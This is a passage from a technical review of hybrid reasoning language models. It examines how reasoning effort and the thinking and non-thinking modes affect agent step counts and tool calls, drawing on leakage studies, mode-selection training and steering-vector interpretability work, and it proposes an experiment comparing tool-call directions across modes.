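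The scaffold made about as much difference as the effort setting. At maximum effort, V4.1-Flash scored between 65.5 and 74.2 on DeepSWE across eight scaffold configurations. That 8.7-point range slightly exceeds the 8.2 points gained by raising the effort from 25 to 100 in mini-SWE, the best of them. Mini-SWE gives the agent a single command-line tool, requires a tool call at every turn and ends the run only when the agent submits a special marker. The agent can't stop just by writing an answer, which may encourage it to keep working, although DeepSeek's own minimal scaffold scored almost as high.

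DeepSeek also gave a single V4.1-Flash agent different amounts of time on FrontierSWE, a set of large programming tasks. The agent's average score rose from 10.5% after one hour to 28.2% after 20 hours, so some of its later work was evidently useful, unlike V3.2's redundant checks.

### Does effort control the number of steps?

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* claims that the effort control the model learned on single answers transfers faithfully to long agentic runs, where it governs "the total amount of exploration and verification across turns". If so, one number would set how long the model keeps working as well as how long it thinks.

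The best evidence for the claim comes from tests of three scaffolds on two benchmarks. In all six combinations, each increase in effort level raised the number of output tokens per run.

This is less clearly transfer. In the same report, DeepSeek describes using the effort levels and length penalty in RL on multi-turn agent tasks as well as on single answers. The model may therefore have learned to vary the length of its agent runs from the agent tasks themselves. Showing transfer would require training a model's effort control only on single answers and then testing it as an agent.

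The data also don't establish the claim about exploration and verification, because DeepSeek reports tokens per run at each effort level but not steps, searches or tests. A run with 2.5 times as many tokens could have 2.5 times as many steps, or the same number of steps with much longer reasoning before each. Accuracy also followed run length only loosely, with plateaus and dips at intermediate effort levels in most of the six combinations. On DeepSWE, the effort setting affected token use and score much less in Claude Code than in DeepSeek's own scaffold.

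*How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026), an independent study, compared the number of turns at different effort levels. On τ²-bench, the simulated customer-service test, more effort produced more output tokens but left the number of turns almost unchanged. On SWE-bench Verified, the number of turns rose with effort. This is probably because the customer's questions largely determine how long a service conversation lasts, whereas a coding agent can always run another test. DeepSeek's claim is therefore plausible for coding but probably doesn't hold for every kind of agent.

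Turning reasoning off seems to have a different effect from turning it down. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), a comparison of eight models on four benchmarks, reports that agents with reasoning disabled compensated by taking longer trajectories. The Qwen3-8B orchestrator that Żywot and colleagues tested on GAIA also took more turns with thinking turned off. Higher effort often led to more self-checking, some of it redundant.

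Together, these results suggest that the number of steps an agent takes follows a U-shaped curve as reasoning effort rises. An agent that doesn't reason may need many steps of trial and error, one that reasons moderately may reach the answer more directly, and one at maximum effort may keep checking after it has finished. The evidence for this curve is still limited because it combines results from different models and tasks. But it is a reason not to treat non-thinking mode as the lowest point on an effort scale, since an agent may take fewer steps once it starts to reason.

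Extra steps also reduce the savings from turning reasoning off, because the model reprocesses its growing context at each step. For example, if every step adds 1,000 tokens, a 20-step run processes 210,000 input tokens in total and a 40-step run processes 820,000. Providers can reuse much of the earlier computation, so the real difference in cost is smaller. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* still concludes that disabling reasoning gives no reliable savings for agents. It also finds that models can fail at higher effort on tasks they solve at lower effort, even when higher effort raises the overall success rate.

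No one, including the company, seems to have published step counts for DeepSeek's own models by mode or effort level. The closest independent test is *GameASG-Bench* (2026), which gave V4-Flash 47 game-development tasks in Claude Code, with a limit of 120 turns.

| V4-Flash | Tasks solved | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 7 of 47 | 37,699 |
| High effort | 19 of 47 | 138,232 |
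| Maximum effort | 18 of 47 | 189,210 |

The increase from 7 to 19 solved tasks is too large to dismiss as chance, but the difference between 19 and 18 is not meaningful. Maximum effort used 37% more reasoning tokens than high effort and passed a larger share of the individual checks, but it did not complete more games. The extra tokens could have gone into more turns or into longer reasoning within the same turns. If many high-effort runs were already close to the 120-turn limit, maximum effort could not have added many turns to them.

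## Experiments that train the modes apart or let the model choose

A hybrid model's non-thinking mode might be a separate behaviour, or it might be the thinking behaviour cut short. If the modes are separate, a developer could train an agent to call tools more often in one mode without changing the other. If they aren't, habits from one mode will probably appear in the other. Most of the evidence comes from studies of mode leakage, which use maths and exam questions without tools, so it applies to tool use only by analogy.

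### Counting second thoughts

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* counts tokens and reflective words (such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively") in the answers of Qwen3-8B and of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode. The reflective-word averages below are the paper's totals divided by the number of answers, apparently ten per question.

| Average per answer | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B, non-thinking | Qwen3-8B, thinking |
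|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (maths problems), tokens | 703 | 958 | 4,384 |
| MATH500, reflective words | 0 | 0.13 | 17 |
| AIME 2024, tokens | 1,729 | 4,062 | 11,395 |
| AIME 2024, reflective words | 0 | 0.6 | 41 |
| GPQA, tokens | 775 | 1,365 | 7,451 |
| GPQA, reflective words | 0 | 0.3 | 33 |

Turning thinking off removes more than 98% of the reflective words. Qwen3's non-thinking answers are still longer than Qwen2.5's, but that may only be because Qwen3 wrote out more of each solution. It is the better model, solving 24% of the AIME problems without thinking, against 7% for Qwen2.5.

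The researchers also had another model, gpt-oss-20b, judge the answers, and it found reasoning outside the think block in 92% to 100% of the non-thinking answers from three Qwen3 models. Such high rates are hard to reconcile with one reflective word in every eight MATH500 answers, unless the judge counted ordinary working as reasoning. But *Path-Lock Expert*, a follow-up by the same group, reports that the judge found no reasoning in Qwen2.5's answers, even though at 703 tokens they must have contained some working too.

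*Beyond Correctness* (2026), which covers models that also read images, defines leakage more clearly. Its rubric counts exposed self-talk, such as an answer that describes an object as facing left and then revises that description, but not a polished explanation in numbered steps. By this standard, much of what Qwen3 writes in non-thinking mode is probably not leakage.

*Demystifying* trained three models from one base, which gives a fairer comparison than two generations of Qwen. On MATH500, the model trained only on direct answers scored 53.1%, averaging 430 tokens and no reflective words per answer. The hybrid in non-thinking mode scored 77.4%, averaging 2,971 tokens and 13 reflective words, and it used only 21 reflective words with thinking on. Its non-thinking mode therefore looks very much like thinking cut short, and the reasoning that leaked into it seems to have helped. The hybrid's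 AIME results are unreliable because the main comparison gives 854 tokens per non-thinking answer, while an appendix table that otherwise matches it gives 5,744.

### Training choices that reduce leakage

The researchers then varied the training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows what happened to its non-thinking answers on MATH500.

| Change in training | Tokens per answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
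| From 20,000 to 140,000 examples | 2,214 → 776 | 60.1 → 63.9 |
| Different questions for each mode instead of the same ones (40,000 examples) | 1,438 → 943 | 62.1 → 61.8 |
| The same change with 80,000 examples | 1,086 → 885 | 63.2 → 56.1 |
| Twice as many non-thinking as thinking examples, instead of roughly equal numbers (80,000) | 1,086 → 761 | 63.2 → 66.8 |
| Thinking examples first, then both kinds, instead of both from the start (20,000) | 2,214 → 871 | 60.1 → 47.3 |
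| The same change with 80,000 examples | 1,086 → 640 | 63.2 → 51.9 |
| The same change with 140,000 examples | 776 → 586 | 63.9 → 63.6 |

More data helped most and didn't lower the score. Training on thinking first, the order Qwen used for its flagships, also shortened the answers a great deal, but with 80,000 examples or fewer it lowered the score by more than 11 points. The researchers suggest, but have not tested, that long thinking examples dominate the training signal when both kinds are mixed, which makes short answers harder to learn. On Llama-3.1-8B, using different questions or changing the order changed the length of MATH500 answers by less than 7%, so these two effects may be specific to Qwen.

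The finding about different questions is useful for designing experiments on tool use. The researchers drew all the questions from one pool of maths problems, so they could separate the modes better without tying either to a particular kind of task.

Their final recipe trains on thinking first and uses 140,000 examples. Compared with training on 80,000 mixed examples, it cut non-thinking answers on MATH500 from 1,086 to 586 tokens and reflective words from 1.2 to 0.1 per answer, with no loss of accuracy. On MMLU-STEM, a set of science and maths exam questions, non-thinking answers became half as long but the score fell from 81.0 to 60.6, which contradicts the researchers' claim that accuracy held up in general. Much of this model's skill in non-thinking mode seems to have come from reasoning that leaked into its answers.

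### Giving each mode its own parameters

*Path-Lock Expert* changes the network itself, giving each mode its own copy of the feed-forward block in every layer. The two modes share the layer's attention part, which gathers information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward block then transforms the result at each position. The last /think or /no_think flag in the prompt selects the copy for the whole answer. The model needs about 1.67 times the storage but no more computation per token.

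During training, each example updates the shared parts and only its own mode's blocks. The paper derives a condition under which sharing the blocks does harm. Let g_N and g_T be the gradients of the non-thinking and thinking losses with respect to a shared block. With equal numbers of examples, a small training step makes the non-thinking mode worse if

g_N · g_T < −‖g_N‖²

Suppose g_T is three times as long as g_N and at an angle of 120 degrees to it. Their dot product is then −1.5‖g_N‖², so the step does harm. Thinking examples contain far more tokens, which can make g_T larger. With separate blocks, g_T has no direct effect on the non-thinking block. The derivation shows that such interference can happen, but not how often.

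The researchers tested the design by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on 54,000 examples, half for each mode. They compared it with an ordinary model fine-tuned from the same starting point.

| Non-thinking mode | Ordinary model | Separate blocks |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, score | 35.3 | 44.7 |
| AIME 2024, tokens | 8,665 | 4,101 |
| AIME 2024, reflective words | 6.0 | 0.35 |
| MATH500, score | 83.3 | 82.4 |
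| MATH500, tokens | 1,040 | 702 |
| GPQA-Diamond, score | 46.0 | 45.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond, tokens | 2,514 | 736 |

Separate blocks made the answers much shorter with little or no loss of accuracy. The 9.3-point gain on AIME is less certain than it looks, because it amounts to only about three of the test's 30 problems. In thinking mode, the two models scored almost the same on AIME (60.0 and 61.3).

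In another experiment, the researchers trained two specialist models from the same base, one for each mode, and averaged their weights. On MATH500, the thinking specialist scored 80.5 and used 4.7 reflective words per answer, while the non-thinking specialist scored 64.3 and used 0.02. The averaged model scored 66.5 and used 2.1, and its answers were between the specialists' in length. This suggests that the modes are points on a scale, at least for this pair of models, since averaging two unrelated behaviours would more likely have produced a model that did neither well.

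These results suggest that shared weights make it harder to keep one mode's answers both short and accurate. They don't show that a hybrid model needs separate parameters, because the earlier recipe brought reflective words down to 0.1 per MATH500 answer in an ordinary model. Shared weights could also make it harder to keep tool-use habits separate. If a developer rewards frequent searching in thinking mode, training changes the feed-forward blocks that the non-thinking mode also uses. With enough examples, the model could still learn to search often in only one mode, but the developer would have to check that it had.

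Separate blocks didn't remove all the leakage either. The researchers built the design on three post-trained models, and on AIME the non-thinking mode wrote more when the starting model already tended to reason at length. They suspect the shared attention carries the habit over, but this is only a guess because the three models differ in many other ways.

The content of the non-thinking examples may matter more than the architecture. When the researchers replaced these examples with condensed answers without reasoning, the non-thinking score fell from 40.0 to 3.3 on AIME and from 80.8 to 64.3 on MATH500. It is unclear from the paper's labels whether both versions started from the same weights. If they did, removing the reasoning from the examples left the non-thinking mode able to solve almost no AIME problems.

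### A non-thinking model that reasons at length

Qwen's July 2025 split separated the modes more fully than Path-Lock Expert did, by giving each its own model. Yet *Path-Lock* reports that the nominally non-thinking model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, averaged 9,932 tokens per answer on AIME 2024.

| AIME 2024 | Score | Tokens | Reflective words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-4B, thinking | 61.7 | 11,596 | 46 |
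| Original Qwen3-4B, non-thinking | 20.7 | 4,636 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 63.3 | 9,932 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with /no_think added | 56.7 | 7,950 | 1.8 |

The new model does about as well as the original does with thinking on, and writes nearly as much, but puts its reasoning in the visible answer. Its answers are sometimes much shorter, averaging only 445 tokens on GPQA-Diamond. Qwen seems to have trained a model that writes long solutions when a problem needs them, rather than one that always answers directly.

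A low count of reflective words doesn't mean that a model isn't reasoning, since the new model wrote almost 10,000 tokens of working with only two of them. Length is also hard to interpret. Elsewhere in the paper, the original Qwen3-4B averages 12,506 tokens on AIME in non-thinking mode, nearly three times the figure above, though different output limits could explain the gap.

Anyone who compares the tool-call rates of Instruct-2507 and Thinking-2507 should therefore not assume that only one of them reasons. The text before each tool call would show how much each model reasoned.

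### Reinforcement learning can blur the boundary

Further training can undo the separation between the modes. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* concludes that much of the improvement from RL in non-thinking mode comes from leakage, in which the trained model more readily uses reasoning it already had in thinking mode. A higher score therefore does not necessarily mean that the model has learned new ways to solve problems.

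*Thinking Leakage* (2026) quantifies this idea with the leakage ratio, the fraction of a gain in non-thinking mode that depends on a thinking-related pattern in the network's internal activity. As an invented example, suppose training raises non-thinking accuracy from 40% to 60%, and blocking the pattern lowers the trained model's accuracy to 45%. Roughly three quarters of the gain would then be leakage. Unlike a word count, the ratio doesn't depend on how the model phrases its reasoning.

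The same problem could affect agent training, including DeepSeek's training of V3.2 on agent tasks without thinking. Comparing the text the model writes before tool calls at the start of training with what it writes there at the end would show whether it had begun to reason in that text.

A direct test of whether tool habits leak between modes would repeat the three-model experiment on agent tasks, training one model only with thinking, one only without, and one in both modes. If the hybrid model's tool-call rate in non-thinking mode fell between those of the two single-mode models, its tool habits would be leaking. None of these leakage studies includes such a test, and *Path-Lock Expert* discusses agents only as a possible application.

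### Training a model to choose its mode

Developers can also leave the choice of mode to the model. *Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models* does this in two phases, starting from the 1.5B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5. The first phase is supervised fine-tuning on 1.7 million examples, each opening with a tag for its mode. After this phase, the 7B model could answer in both formats but selected thinking mode for most maths problems, including easy ones.

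The second phase uses RL to improve the choice. For each question, the model writes two answers in each mode, and a reward function scores all four. The better answer within each mode earns a reward. The mode with the higher average score also earns one, which applies only to the opening tag. In symbols, the advantage of token t is

A_t = A_within + [t is the mode tag] · α · A_between

where the bracket is 1 for the tag and 0 for every other token, and α sets how much the choice of mode counts. The non-thinking mode gets a head start of 0.2. If thinking averages 0.8 and non-thinking 0.7, non-thinking wins by 0.9 to 0.8, and training makes its tag more likely for that kind of question.

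The researchers measure the result by hybrid accuracy, which they define as the share of questions on which the model, when free to choose, picks the correct mode. To determine the correct mode for a question, they force the model to answer it several times in each mode. The mode with the higher average score counts as correct, or the one with shorter answers if the scores are close. Wu and colleagues used a similar design for tools, comparing forced runs with the model's free choice.

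On MATH500, the 7B model's hybrid accuracy rose from 34.2% after the first phase to 71.9% after the second. The improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that never thought would probably have scored about 66% after the first phase. A model that always thinks scores the share of questions on which thinking is the correct choice, and since the model used thinking mode on most questions after the first phase, that share was probably around a third. Training changes the answers in both modes, so the right baseline for the final model could be higher or lower than 66%.

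Other results show more clearly that the model learned when to think. After RL, the 7B model thought less often about easier problems. Its share of answers with thinking fell during training, while the 1.5B model's share rose, presumably because the smaller model needed to reason more often. RL also made the model think more often about programming problems, and its scores on them improved, although the RL data contained no code. A tendency to reason can thus carry over to a new kind of task. A tendency to call tools might too, but these models had no tools.

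### Choosing at every turn of an agent run

An agent can choose its mode before each action. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to do this on four tool-use benchmarks: ScienceWorld (school science in a text simulation), WebShop (online shopping), AppWorld (everyday tasks in simulated apps) and DeepSearch (factual questions with a search tool).

Their method, RACE, is based on the idea that a plan can remain useful for several turns. The researchers took successful runs and deleted the reasoning after a certain turn, but kept the actions and results. The model could often still produce the next few actions of the original run, though how long this lasted varied a lot.

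Generating new actions for every possible deletion would take too much computation, so RACE checks probabilities instead. It goes through a successful run from the second turn onwards and tries deleting each block of reasoning. For every action from that turn on, it calculates

d = ℓ(action | context with the reasoning) − ℓ(action | context without it)

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token. The deletion stands only if d is at most 0.001 for all these actions, which means that their tokens become on average no more than about 0.1% less probable. The researchers fine-tune the model on the shortened runs. They then apply RL, which stops rewarding the unnecessary reasoning and trains the model to close its think block immediately at those turns.

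In one ScienceWorld task, the trained model had to make violet paint. It reasoned at length and tried to pick up the red paint, but the simulator returned an error because paint is a liquid. The model reasoned again, more briefly, and poured the red paint into a cup. It then added the blue paint, mixed the two and completed the task, with an empty think block before each of these actions.

The table gives success rates, with average reasoning tokens per run in brackets.

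| Qwen3.5-9B | ScienceWorld | WebShop | AppWorld | DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 18.5% (2,210) | 15.6% (2,713) | 46.2% (3,134) | 29.3% (1,281) |
| Ordinary fine-tuning and RL | 74.6% (2,073) | 52.0% (2,702) | 65.3% (3,545) | 35.8% (2,163) |
| RACE | 73.3% (1,403) | 53.4% (535) | 65.1% (1,900) | 35.0% (822) |

Nearly all the improvement in success came from training on the tasks, with or without RACE. Compared with ordinary training, RACE cut reasoning by 32% to 80%, with success rates within 1.4 points. A simpler method, AdaptThink, gives each successful run a small bonus proportional to its share of turns without thinking. It scored 68.7% on AppWorld, higher than RACE, though chance could explain the difference. It did worse than RACE on the other three benchmarks.

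Besides these specially trained models, the researchers tested DART, a method that leaves the released weights unchanged. The model drafts several tool calls in non-thinking mode and thinks only if the drafts disagree. With DART, it used 25% to 36% fewer reasoning tokens than when it could think at every turn, except on DeepSearch, where it used 3% more. Success fell by less than a point on two benchmarks and rose by about three points on the others. Much of the thinking before tool calls therefore seems to add little to success with the released weights too.

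Cheng and colleagues give no tool-call counts, but their figures allow a rough estimate of the number of turns:

turns per run ≈ reasoning tokens per run ÷ (tokens per block of reasoning × share of turns with reasoning)

On every benchmark except AppWorld, the model could make at most one tool call per turn, so the estimate is also close to the number of calls.

| RACE, after fine-tuning → after RL | ScienceWorld | WebShop | AppWorld | DeepSearch |
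|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns without reasoning | 37% → 70% | 7% → 56% | 8% → 52% | 2% → 6% |
| Estimated turns per run | 24 → 17 | 9 → 12 | 13 → 13 | 7 → 7 |

Reasoning at far fewer turns did not consistently make the runs longer. On ScienceWorld, runs got shorter, probably because success rose from 43% to 73% and a failing agent can continue until the 30-turn limit. On WebShop, the model took about three more turns, perhaps because it checked more product pages. On AppWorld, it stopped reasoning at nearly half of its turns, and the length of its runs hardly changed. The Qwen3-8B orchestrator took more turns with thinking off. It could not reason at any turn, including those where a plan would have prevented a loop, whereas RACE teaches a model to skip reasoning only where the next actions don't depend on it.

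## What happens inside the network when a model decides to call a tool

Counting tool calls shows how often a model makes them in each mode, but not whether the same computation leads to them in both. Open weights let researchers record that computation and change it.

At every layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token position, called an activation. In Qwen3-8B the list has 4,096 entries. Suppose researchers average the activations just before the model calls a tool, and again just before it answers in text. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a direction in activation space. Steering means adding a multiple of that direction while the model runs:

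h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is the direction and α is the strength, which is negative when researchers subtract v. If adding v produces tool calls and adding a random vector of the same length does not, the model's decision depends on something along v. Reading information from an activation is weaker evidence, because the model may not use it.

### A direction for calling tools

*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a direction in seven models. These were five Qwen hybrids (Qwen3 at 4B, 8B and 14B, and Qwen3.5 at 4B and 9B), Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and Granite-3.3-8B. Most of the analysis concerns Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode, where each prompt ends with an empty think block. The first token the model writes then reveals its decision, because it is either the marker that opens a tool call or ordinary text.

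An agent's prompt contains hundreds of tokens that could affect this decision. To isolate one cause, the researchers wrote pairs of coding requests that differ only in the verb. In one pair, the model has a tool for writing files, and the user asks it to "save" or "explore" the function body in a file. The model calls the tool for "save" and replies in text for "explore". The study used 500 such pairs for each model, 300 to find the direction and 200 to test it.

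The researchers then ran the "explore" version of each request but replaced a single activation with its counterpart from the "save" version. In Qwen3-8B's early layers, the activation at the verb mattered most. By layer 24 of 36, the activation at the last position of the prompt mattered most, and replacing it produced a tool call in every test pair. The study calls the average difference between the two versions' activations at that point the "tool-call vector".

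| Qwen3-8B | Adding the vector: text replies that became calls | Subtracting it: calls that became text replies |
|---|---|---|
| Coding requests | 100% | 100% |
| Web search, database queries and email | 100% | 100% |
| Customer-service conversations (τ²-bench) | 70.0% | 36.7% |
| Requests with no action verb | Not tested | 93.1% |

The perfect scores on coding are less impressive because the researchers kept only pairs in which the verb already flipped the decision. For search, databases and email, they also adjusted the vector's length using examples from each domain. The τ²-bench result is stronger evidence, because the researchers used the coding vector unchanged on conversations with 16 to 43 tools and thousands of tokens of history. A random vector of the same length flipped at most 1.5% of the decisions.

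Transfer varied between models. Adding the vector to Qwen3.5-4B turned only 7.5% of its τ²-bench text replies into calls, even though the vector's training pairs came from the same benchmark. In both Qwen3.5 models, the researchers had to intervene at the input to the last layer, where a vector can work simply by raising the score of the call marker. The Qwen3.5 results are therefore weaker evidence about how the models decide to call a tool.

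All these figures concern the first token of a reply. Gong and colleagues did not check whether the calls had valid arguments or helped with the task.

### A default to call

The study's main finding is that the scaffold's text in the prompt creates a strong tendency to call a tool, which the user's request can suppress. The researchers removed parts of that text and measured the average probability of a call. They used verbs such as "handle" and "process" in neutral requests, and verbs such as "explore" and "discuss" in analysis requests.

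| Text supplied to Qwen3-8B | Neutral request | Analysis request |
|---|---|---|
| Role instructions, tool list and call format | 85% | 0.4% |
| Without the tool list | 95% | 41% |
| Without the call format | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Call format only | 100% | 99.5% |

The call format, a short explanation of how to write a call, is enough to make the model try to call a tool when it has none. Adding the tool list makes the model respond more to what the user wants. This fits Ke and colleagues' finding that Qwen3-4B made most of its needless calls when the prompt supplied no tools.

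The tendency also requires a task. With the full scaffold text, greetings and unrelated questions produced no calls, while a task with no verb produced calls 32% of the time.

To see how the request changes the decision, the researchers examined layers 20 to 23, where most of the difference between the paired requests builds up. The feed-forward blocks contributed 78% of the difference and attention the rest. They split the blocks' output into 655,360 features, each of which responds to a pattern in the text and pushes the activation in a fixed direction. Features that were more active on analysis requests contributed about twice as much to the difference as those more active on requests to execute something. Switching off five features that pushed against calling a tool raised the call rate on analysis requests from 3.0% to 25.5%, while switching off five others of this kind from the same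 layers had almost no effect.

This is good evidence that suppression happens, but the probabilities Gong and colleagues report suggest they are wrong that execution verbs largely leave the default unchanged. In one test, the average chance of a call was 85.5% with neutral verbs, 99.9% with execution verbs and 0.8% with analysis verbs. Relative to neutral verbs, execution verbs raised the odds of a call by a factor of about 240, and analysis verbs lowered them by a factor of about 730. Odds calculated from averages are rough, but the request seems able to either raise or lower the chance of a call, with the lowering effect somewhat stronger.

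The verb's effect also depends on which tool is available.

| Share of requests with a call | Tool for writing files | Tool for submitting reviews |
|---|---|---|
| "Write ..." | 100% | 34% |
| "Review ..." | 4% | 100% |

The word "review" therefore suppresses tool calls when the only tool can write files, but makes them more likely when the tool can submit a review.

### What this means for the think tag

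The tool list and call format may cause much of the behaviour that users attribute to the mode. In DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, changing the mode also changed the call format, which is itself a powerful trigger for tool calls.

The scaffold cannot explain a difference between modes when the prompts are otherwise identical, as in Ke and colleagues' comparison, but it can change how large that difference looks. Suppose, hypothetically, that thinking divides the odds of a tool call by 7.4. If the model calls a tool on 50% of tasks without thinking under one scaffold, turning thinking on lowers the rate to 12%. If it does so on 99.3% of tasks under another, the rate falls only to 95%. A researcher using the second scaffold might conclude that the mode hardly matters, even though its effect on the odds is the same.

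Gong and colleagues do not report testing the vector in thinking mode. Their method would need changes for that mode, because the first token opens the reasoning and the model decides later whether to call a tool. The reasoning might act like an analysis verb. A sentence such as "I can work this out directly" could activate the same suppressing features, but nobody has checked.

### Other evidence on tool decisions

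Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, found a similar direction using a different method. They ranked a few thousand questions by how likely the model was to start its reply with a tool call, then compared its activations on questions at the two ends of the ranking. Steering along this direction moved the call rate from near zero to 82% or more in all five models they tested, including Qwen3-8B. The direction also worked on six tools they had not used to find it.

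Some of the extra calls were useful. On factual questions about obscure subjects, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 almost never searched by default and answered 29% correctly. Steering raised its accuracy to 56%, with about 1.1 searches per question. The model evidently could use search well but was not disposed to.

The same study also shows that a single direction does not capture the whole decision, so other information about each question must matter too. When the researchers set every activation to the same position along the direction, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 called a tool on only 16% of questions, even at a very high setting, compared with 82% when they added the direction. Chen and colleagues also had to bypass the reasoning step to read the decision in models that think first, so their results don't show what happens after a model has reasoned. Both studies used Qwen3-8B, but neither compares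 its direction with the other's.

The choice of tool seems partly separate from the decision to call one. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to steer eight models from one named tool to another and succeeded on 56% to 78% of tool pairs. By contrast, when Chen and colleagues made Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 call tools more often, it still chose the appropriate tool at least 90% of the time.

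A model's activations can also contain information that it doesn't act on. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's activations, before it wrote anything, whether a task needed a tool. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier scored the first higher between 89% and 96% of the time, yet the models still made many needless calls. The researchers then used the classifier to choose the opening sentence of each reply, which stated either that the model needed a tool or that it didn't. Tool calls fell by 38%, and accuracy fell by only 1.7 points. Thinking may help in a similar way, by turning information the model already has into a decision. But when the researchers just told models to reason about whether they needed a tool, the models also skipped many useful calls.

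### Where thinking differs from not thinking

The earliest steering work on reasoning models was about how they reason rather than whether they use tools. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied three smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. They found directions for expressing uncertainty, testing examples, adding background knowledge and backtracking, which means abandoning one approach for another. On 50 new tasks, adding a direction made the corresponding behaviour more common, and subtracting it made the behaviour rarer.

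Most of these directions were distinct, so "thinking" probably combines several tendencies that training could change separately. The uncertainty direction is an obvious one to test on agents, because a model that expresses more doubt might search more. However, the models in the study had no tools and were not hybrids.

*Thinking Leakage* comes closer to locating the switch between modes. For each of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and MiniCPM4.1-8B, it averages the model's activations over the text written in each mode, then subtracts the non-thinking average from the thinking one. Adding the resulting direction at layer 20 in non-thinking mode closed about 70% of the accuracy gap between the modes on 120 competition maths problems. The models also wrote many more phrases typical of reasoning.

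This is strong evidence that a hybrid's modes differ along a direction that affects its behaviour. But the direction comes from text the model has already started writing, so it may represent reasoning through a problem rather than the effect of the think tag. A simple next step would be to add the direction to a non-thinking agent's activations and count its tool calls.

A few tokens can strongly affect the mode. In Qwen3-8B's prompt, *Mid-Think* (2026) combines the line break that follows an empty think block in non-thinking mode with the word "Okay", which often opens the model's reasoning in thinking mode. The model then scored 92.3% on MATH-500 with an average of 2,753 tokens, compared with 83.2% in non-thinking mode (1,012 tokens) and 94.6% in thinking mode (5,557 tokens). The prompt can evidently produce behaviour between the two modes, at least on maths.

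Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, argue for a sharper division. In a 7B model distilled from R1, they found a few very active features during thinking and more diffuse activity when they forced the think block to stay empty. This is weak evidence about hybrids, because DeepSeek did not train that model to have two modes. The researchers also trained a separate feature dictionary for each mode, with different settings, so some of the contrast may come from the dictionaries.

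### A proposed test for one disposition or two

None of these studies compares the tool-call direction between modes. The following design is a proposal for doing so.

A hybrid might have one rule for deciding when to call a tool, with reasoning only changing the information that goes into it. Alternatively, training may have taught it a separate rule for each mode. If h is the activation just before the visible reply, a simple model of the decision in mode m is

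P(call) = σ(h · v_m + b_m)

where σ is again the logistic function, v_m is the tool-call direction and b_m sets how easily the model calls a tool. With one disposition, v and b are the same in both modes, and only h changes. With two, v differs. A hybrid could also share v but have a different b in each mode, which would amount to one mechanism with two thresholds.

In the experiment, researchers would give Qwen3-8B the same requests and tool list in both modes. They would record the activation at the same point after the closing think tag, with the think block empty in non-thinking mode and containing the model's finished reasoning in thinking mode. They would find the direction separately in each mode, measure the angle between the two directions, and then use each direction to steer the other mode.

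| Measurement | Prediction for one disposition | Prediction for two dispositions |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the two directions | As high as between two halves of the data from one mode | Clearly lower |
| Steering one mode with the other's direction | Works about as well as the mode's own direction | Works little better than a random vector |
| Call rates when activations sit at the same point along the direction | The same in both modes | Different |
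| Switching off suppressing features found in non-thinking mode | Raises the call rate in both modes | Raises it mainly in non-thinking mode |

If the directions match but the third measurement shows different call rates, the model probably has one mechanism with two thresholds. Comparing the two halves of the data is necessary because activations are noisy, so even two estimates of the same direction won't match perfectly. Unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within 0.02 of zero, so even a similarity of 0.3 would mean that the modes share something.

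Directions close to the output will look alike in both modes however the model reached its decision, because both modes open a tool call with the same marker. Wu and colleagues found that steering at the last layer did little more than raise the score of the tool's name, while steering in the middle layers had a further effect. The comparison between modes should therefore focus on the layers where the decision forms, around 20 to 23 in Qwen3-8B, and remove the part of each direction that directly raises the marker's score.

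In thinking mode, the model may also have decided whether to call a tool before it closes the think block. If the reasoning ends with a plan to search, the activation after the closing tag may only reflect that plan. Researchers should therefore steer at the end of the prompt as well, before any reasoning, and see whether the reasoning changes. They should also paste the same reasoning into the visible context after an empty think block. If the call rate then matches that of thinking mode, the content of the reasoning affects the rate more than the tags around it do.

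*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) is a precedent for checking an internal finding in both modes. It studied how models judge sources, using measurements taken before any reasoning, and then ran Qwen3-32B and three Claude models with thinking on and off. The main weaknesses appeared in both modes. That comparison covered only behaviour, whereas the proposed test would also compare the internal directions.

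The test could use the code, paired requests and feature dictionaries that Gong and colleagues have already released. They say a single 96 GB graphics card is enough to reproduce their experiments. Researchers running the test would mainly need to generate Qwen3-8B's reasoning for the same requests. They would have to keep all the pairs, including those where the verb no longer changes the decision, because keeping only pairs that behave alike in both modes would favour the hypothesis of one disposition.
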